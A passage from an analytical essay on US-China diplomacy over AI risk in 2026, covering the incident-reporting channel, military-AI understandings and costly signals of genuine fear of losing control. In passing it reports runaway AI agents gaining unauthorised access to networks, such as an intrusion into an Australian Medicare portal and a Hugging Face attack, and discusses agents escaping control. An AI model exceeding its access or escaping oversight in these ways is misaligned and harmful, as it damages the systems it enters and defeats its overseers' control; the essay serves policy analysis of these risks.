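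Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that produced the glossary, thinks opinion is shifting. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both begun to discuss AGI in public. If the heads of China's leading laboratories expect AGI, Sullivan's remark about Chinese officials may already be going out of date, at least for their advisers.

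Xiao regards misuse by criminals and terrorists as the most promising subject for the two governments and puts malfunctions of advanced systems second. Xiao suggests shared testing methods, incident reports and a joint technical group for malfunctions, and a named contact in each government for emergencies. These proposals are meant to manage accidents while both countries keep building AI. Xiao also describes a gap between the people in companies and universities who understand the most advanced systems and the officials with the authority to act. If that gap exists, fear among Chinese scientists could take a long time to affect Chinese policy.

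### Which explanation fits?

Beijing may be making these statements because its concern is real and growing, as Chan believes. Its warnings did become broader in 2026 and came from more senior figures. But Chen's article, the new framework and Guo's statements appeared within three days of one another, less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, which is about when a government preparing to bargain would have released them. The *People's Daily* article came out after both that visit and the November summit in Shenzhen, which suggests that the warnings are more than preparation for a summit, although a government gives up very little by publishing an article.

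A second explanation is that Beijing uses safety to obtain something else, usually chips. McGuire believes this, and the turn to export controls in Geneva and the last of Xi's five sentences both fit this view. Xiao, who wants the talks to succeed, asks the two sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before they meet. But a government that sincerely believed the chip controls were unjust would also keep mentioning them. Washington could test the explanation by proposing a safety measure unrelated to chips, such as sharing a method for detecting agents that escape. The bargaining explanation would look weaker if Beijing accepted while the controls stayed in place, and stronger if American concessions on chips made Beijing lose interest in safety.

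Beijing may also see loss of control as a danger that Americans are creating and should therefore deal with. The state security ministry's choice of the German wiki case fits this view, and so does Xi's remark that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". One way to check is to see whether regulators investigate a Chinese case like Tencent's as openly as the ministry publicised OpenAI's. If they only ever discuss American cases, they are treating America, rather than the technology, as the problem.

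Remler's explanation, that Beijing can fear losing control of AI without wanting a treaty about it, fits the published texts best. It accounts for the yearly frameworks for companies, Chen's demand for Party leadership, and the preference for the United Nations, where China would not have to negotiate as the weaker of two parties. It does not require anyone in Beijing to be lying. It would be less convincing if China offered to accept checks that Beijing did not control, such as foreign inspectors at a data centre or a duty to report Chinese incidents to Washington within days.

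A government that feared losing control of AI and one that was only bargaining would both call for human control, so public statements can't show which describes Beijing. Decisions that held back China's own AI development would be better evidence. If Beijing stopped a leading Chinese laboratory from training a system because its engineers could not be sure of controlling it, and asked Washington for nothing in return, the decision would be hard to explain as bargaining. Foreigners might never hear of the decision itself, but the laboratory's employees and foreign customers would notice the delay.

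Early in September, Xiao complained that Beijing had not yet set out a public agenda for the renewed talks, which left most of the proposals to the Americans. This is odd whether Beijing is frightened or bargaining, since it would be expected to propose safeguards in the first case and state its terms in the second. Perhaps Chinese officials had not agreed among themselves. The intelligence service, the Foreign Ministry and the standards committee each describe a different danger, so which of them leads the Chinese side may reveal more about Beijing's view than another speech would.

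## What the shared fear has produced, and whether it lasts

Whatever each government fears most, the two have found something to agree on five times since 2023.

| When and where | What the two sides accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2023, Woodside** | Governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI | Which risks, and what the talks should lead to |
| **November 2024, Lima** | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Other weapons, and AI that advises the person deciding |
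| **May 2026, Beijing** | The two governments would hold a dialogue on AI | Its subject and its date |
| **September 2026, Washington** | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| **November 2026, Shenzhen** | By the American account, people should take part in military decisions that use AI | Nearly everything, since no joint text contains it |

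None of the five limits how capable either country's AI may become, and none lets either government check what the other is doing.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

At Woodside, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed only that their governments should talk. The talks consisted of one meeting in Geneva, where the Chinese side changed the subject to export controls. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the dialogue as one pillar of a steadier relationship, much like the climate talks of earlier years, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk and put its National Security Council and State Department in charge.

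The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the most specific text that both governments have endorsed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that it was not a formal agreement. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and the negotiators bargained only over when and where to announce the statement.

In a brief announcement after the Beijing summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI. He said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he named no danger (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent had meanwhile described the planned protocol as aimed at criminals and terrorists. The rest of the summit was just as ambiguous. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to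 Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

The first round of the new dialogue took place in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the negotiators discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats. The presidents approved the dialogue and the incident channel a few days later.

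ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. The Americans wrote "SI", for superintelligence, where the Chinese wrote "AI", and Beijing's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This difference is larger than it looks, because the two terms ordinarily mean different things. Xi proposed to Trump that week that they guard together against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", which mainly reflects a fear of criminals. An official who read only the American text might instead think the governments had set up a channel for accidents with superhuman machines.

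Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

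The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's own account. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's gun that shot down a single drone autonomously would break the first rule but probably not the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It also notes that the Chinese account of the meeting contains nothing specific about military systems. Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as he had in July.

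Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Seven weeks before the meeting, the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command would not necessarily break the understanding. On a loose reading, a human is involved even if an officer launches a thousand drones and lets them choose their targets.

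After returning to Washington, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but he did not publish any. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, again within the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. The two armed forces have been more active, discussing crisis communications in Washington at the start of November and safety at sea in Shanghai in the week of the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

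### What rivals can agree on without parity or trust

Several writers think this is roughly what one should want for now, though it may seem little to show for three years of summits. They reason that warnings, shared definitions and testing methods can help two rivals who are neither equal nor friendly.

Parity matters for a freeze because a freeze locks in the capability gap, but a warning doesn't change the gap. If an American company tells Beijing that one of its agents has got into a Chinese network, the United States gives up no capability, and a Chinese company can report an accident without accepting second place. Both countries gain when the victim knows the cause. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University argues that, in a mistrustful atmosphere, governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

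A warning also requires little trust, because engineers who hear that an agent has entered a particular network can look for it. The warning is most believable if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, since a government caught attacking its rival would have an obvious reason to blame a runaway agent.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) bases its case on Beijing's self-interest. It suggests that the Communist Party worries less about its own laboratories, which it believes it has under control, than about an American one rushing out a dangerous model. Nationwide chaos caused by AI could threaten the Party's rule wherever the AI was built, so Beijing should want to know what Washington is doing to prevent it. This argument would hold even if Beijing never intended to slow its own AI development.

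Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he expects each country to make its own systems safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and wants the two to exchange what they learn. He would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. China has something to offer in return, since its regulators have spent four years building a system for registering and testing models. Sheehan would not accept Chinese safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks a government that adopted them as a concession would do so half-heartedly.

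MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want even less. They would have technical experts meet regularly to discuss a short list of problems, such as hacking, weapons and unreliable systems, and put off red lines until the two sides had built up some confidence. The September agreement fits their expectations well, since it provides for urgent messages but contains no red lines.

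One American interest in talks is intelligence gathering. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say that talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That selfish reason to attend will probably last longer than a generous one would. But Chinese officials can read the same reporting, so they have good reason to reveal as little as they can.

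The main obstacle to the incident channel is domestic. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Triolo thought an agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country might qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher bar, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would require companies to reveal a great deal about their systems and might lead officials to ignore the alerts, while a high one might mean the first message arrived after the damage.

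The channel would also depend on how quickly the company detects and reports an incident. A hotline between presidents would not have shortened Australia's 12-week wait, because OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion and slow to report it. A law requiring American companies to report intrusions within 72 hours of discovering them would do more for Beijing than another clause in a joint text, and Washington could pass it without asking China for anything.

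### Can talks take the place of limits?

A hotline lets a president say something is being done about the danger without doing anything that costs money or slows a company down. In 1963 the superpowers set up a hotline and signed a test ban, then kept building warheads. The Center for American Progress fears a similar result with AI. It says an American proposal for laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about attacks is insufficient for the danger.

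Cooperation on safety could also make a pause harder to reach, because better safety methods make racing less frightening. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races faces a 15 per cent risk of losing control of its AI. Suppose shared testing methods cut that risk to 10 per cent without slowing anyone down. At a capability gap of 0.2, the laggard would then pause only if it thought losing control was at least about 5.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 3.6 times before.

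But the same methods reduce the danger by a third if both countries race anyway, as they are doing now. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The dialogue is therefore very unlikely to have displaced a limit he was about to sign. The Center for American Progress also points out that his reason depends on what China would do, and that talks are one way to find out. Any later limit would need the same groundwork, including agreement on what is dangerous and somebody to call when something dangerous happens.

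That reply holds only if the talks advance, which can be checked against the five things the Center for American Progress said the September meetings should produce.

| Proposal | Position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| **An "AI red phone"** | Agreed in September, with no public rules for its use |
| **A definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI** | None published |
| **A working group on slowing development, with a date** | A date for the wider dialogue, but no such group announced |
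| **A joint declaration that both will share research on controlling AI** | None |
| **A statement by both presidents on loss of control** | None, though Xi's side speaks of human control |

The two governments have taken up the least demanding proposal. This proves little after two or three months, since definitions take time. If the table looked the same at the end of 2027, the objection would be much stronger. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel might prove insufficient, depending on where the technology goes, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. He does not say how they would know when to do so, which is a serious gap because each government would be tempted to wait longer.

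### What could strengthen or weaken the fear

A treaty based on shared fear of losing control of AI depends on that fear lasting. A government can become less afraid even if its rival's arsenal has not changed, whereas missiles stay in their silos whether or not anyone is thinking about them. The record since 2023 is short, but it already shows several pressures on that fear.

Visible incidents push governments towards agreement quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. There had been no official dialogue since Geneva, and Xiao complains that the gap grew to more than two years. About five weeks after the announcement, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks. The Hugging Face attack came in July, and the incident channel followed in September. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching such incidents "very closely".

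Yet each shock produced a remedy for what had just happened. Mythos led to talks about keeping hackers away from powerful models, and runaway agents led to a channel for reporting them. The fear may also fade. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their July disclosures and had largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. That was reasonable if the safeguards work, but it means a scare may stop a laboratory for only a few weeks. And since most known incidents were American, Beijing can conclude that Americans are careless rather than that AI is dangerous.

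A narrower capability gap makes the leader less willing to slow down, and a wider one gives the trailing country more reason to object to being held in place. Commentators on each side have nonetheless used the gap to explain the talks, attributing the other side's interest in safety to weakness. Chan thinks China became more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

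The sequence of events doesn't support either explanation very well. Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, while the two governments stopped talking. In 2026 the gap in hacking ability narrowed somewhat, and talks resumed. If a narrowing gap had been the main cause, Washington should have become more reluctant to talk. A sudden change in the gap could matter much more than these small ones, particularly if AI systems took over AI research in one country first.

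Growing confidence that people can control AI would weaken the fear directly, and the leading country might gain that confidence first. Sheehan notes that safety research on the most advanced systems is long established in the United States and newer in China. In the earlier example of inspections, America held back because the 9 per cent chance that a clean report was wrong was below its own 10 per cent risk of losing control. If American engineers cut their risk of losing control to 8 per cent, the same clean report would no longer be enough, and America would build even though nothing in China had changed.

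If the engineers were right, this would be partly good news, because the danger would have shrunk. If they were overconfident, the agreement would collapse when it was most needed. Sharing control methods would keep the two countries' levels of confidence closer together, but it would not protect them from a mistake they were both making. There is little sign of this pressure so far, because the 2026 incidents have mostly reduced confidence, but it could appear in a year with few incidents.

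Domestic politics has done the most visible damage. Biden's officials opened the talks, Trump's let them lapse, and more than a year of his second term passed before he agreed to resume them. Xi was in power throughout, so the interruption came from the American side. The statement on nuclear weapons seems to have fared better, since the Shenzhen understanding extends the same idea to other military decisions. A new president would also give up nothing by keeping the nuclear statement. Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, has said he wants "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and a limit on the most advanced systems might well do that.

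The dialogue is also vulnerable because the governments gave it to their trade teams. Fudan University researchers describe these teams as a frequent and fairly stable channel, which is an advantage over occasional meetings of diplomats. They also expect the AI talks to lean towards trade and export controls, the subjects that Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out. The trade truce that the teams manage was due to run out on 10 November, and in September the two governments extended it by only two months. If the truce broke down, the AI dialogue could lose the teams that run it. Moving the talks elsewhere would be awkward too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in overseeing advanced AI, and finds in both countries the gap between expertise and authority that Xiao described.

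Suspicion that the other side is only pretending to be afraid weakens every other reason to agree. In September the two governments made nearly the same accusation. Trump called the fears about AI a conspiracy that pleased only China, and Beijing's officials and media called American warnings "fearmongering" meant to keep China behind. Less than two weeks later they still agreed on the incident channel, which committed them to little. The suspicion would matter far more to a limit, since a government that thinks its rival is pretending will expect it to cheat.

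Misreading can also make a rival look more frightened than it is. After the Chinese intelligence chief published his article on AI that month, an American official told the Los Angeles Times that it reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. The newspaper described it as a warning about runaway AI. But the six risks in the article were mostly about hostile foreigners and did not include loss of control. An American who expected Beijing to share the fear of losing control of AI could read that fear into the article and later be disappointed.

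### Steps that a pretender would not take

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that suspicious governments come to believe each other through costly signals, which are steps that an insincere government would find too damaging to take. Words don't qualify, because anyone can say them. One of his main cases is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that a Soviet leader planning to attack would have avoided. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return.

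Kydd's reasoning concerns whether a state is hostile, but it also applies to whether a state is afraid. Suppose a government stops its laboratories from automating AI research for six months and loses progress it values at 3. If it really fears losing control of AI, it also values the reduced danger at 2, so its net loss is 1. A government that only pretends to be afraid loses the full 3. If the halt persuades the rival to hold back too, and either kind of government values that at 2, the frightened one gains 1 overall and the pretender loses 1. Only the frightened government would halt, so a halt is evidence to the rival that the fear is real.

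Installing a hotline requires almost no sacrifice, so a government would do it whether it feared losing control of AI or only pretended to, and its rival would learn nothing. The halt would also fail as a signal if fooling the rival were worth 4 to the pretender, because that is more than the 3 it would lose by halting. Signals therefore have to require a larger sacrifice when a government could gain more by deceit, and in a race to superintelligence the gains may be large. A signal must also be visible and hard to explain by some other motive.

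The restrictions of June 2026 are the best American candidates for something the shared fear has produced. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off foreign access to both models, and Anthropic took Fable off the market for weeks. The administration then set up a framework for releasing advanced models, which the Center for American Progress describes as secret licensing, and exempted Chinese open-weight models from it. American companies therefore faced tighter rules at home than their Chinese competitors did, which a government that cared only about winning would hesitate to allow.

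But the order was an export control, which fits a fear of foreigners using the model better than a fear of the model itself. Washington reportedly considered acting against the Chinese models too but held back after American technology companies objected, so the exemption was not a concession meant to reassure anyone. The framework covers the release of models but not their training. Its terms are also secret, so Beijing cannot learn much from it.

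Beijing has asked for a signal of this kind. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV posted that the United States must first prove that its rules bind its own companies, and suggested public rules and outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met this demand already, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits from January 2028. This overstates what the federal government has done, because the investigations and the law come from the states, whose power to regulate AI the administration has been fighting in court.

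China's best candidate for a measure produced by the shared fear is its system for registering and testing models, which is visible, binds its own companies and has been in force for years. But a government with no fear of losing control of AI would have built most of this system. Its first rules protected the Party's control over information, and by Sheehan's account the system did not dramatically slow innovation.

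Beijing would sacrifice more by stopping a leading developer from publishing its strongest model, since open models are how China spreads its technology abroad. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts heard a hint of such restrictions in Xi's July speech. Even this step would be hard to interpret, because Beijing might withhold a model to keep criminals from using it, or because the model had become good enough to be worth hiding from Americans. A halt in training would be clearer, because China would give up capability and gain only safety.

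Some evidence of concern is more convincing than words but requires less than a sacrifice. Sheehan argues that officials cannot easily fake having thought hard about a risk, and that a few hours of technical discussion often reveal whether they have. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that the United States show Beijing what it has observed and what it is doing about it, and calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far. A full briefing would do the United States modest harm by exposing its mistakes and some of its methods. It could show that the Americans understand the danger, but not that they would give up anything to avoid it.

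Neither government has clearly sent a costly signal that it fears losing control of AI. The nearest thing to one came when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in the summer. They gave up time in a close race for reasons a Chinese engineer would recognise, although fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would also explain the decision. Beijing could reasonably conclude that some American laboratories are worried, but not that Washington is.

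Washington could turn such pauses into a signal of its own by making them compulsory. It could publish a rule requiring any company that lost track of its agents to stop training until outside auditors were satisfied. If every leading American laboratory stopped for a month, the US lead would shrink from seven months to about six. If only China stopped, it would fall eight months behind, an equally large change but harder to accept for a government that already dislikes second place. It is easier for the United States to go first, and it has more incidents to act on.
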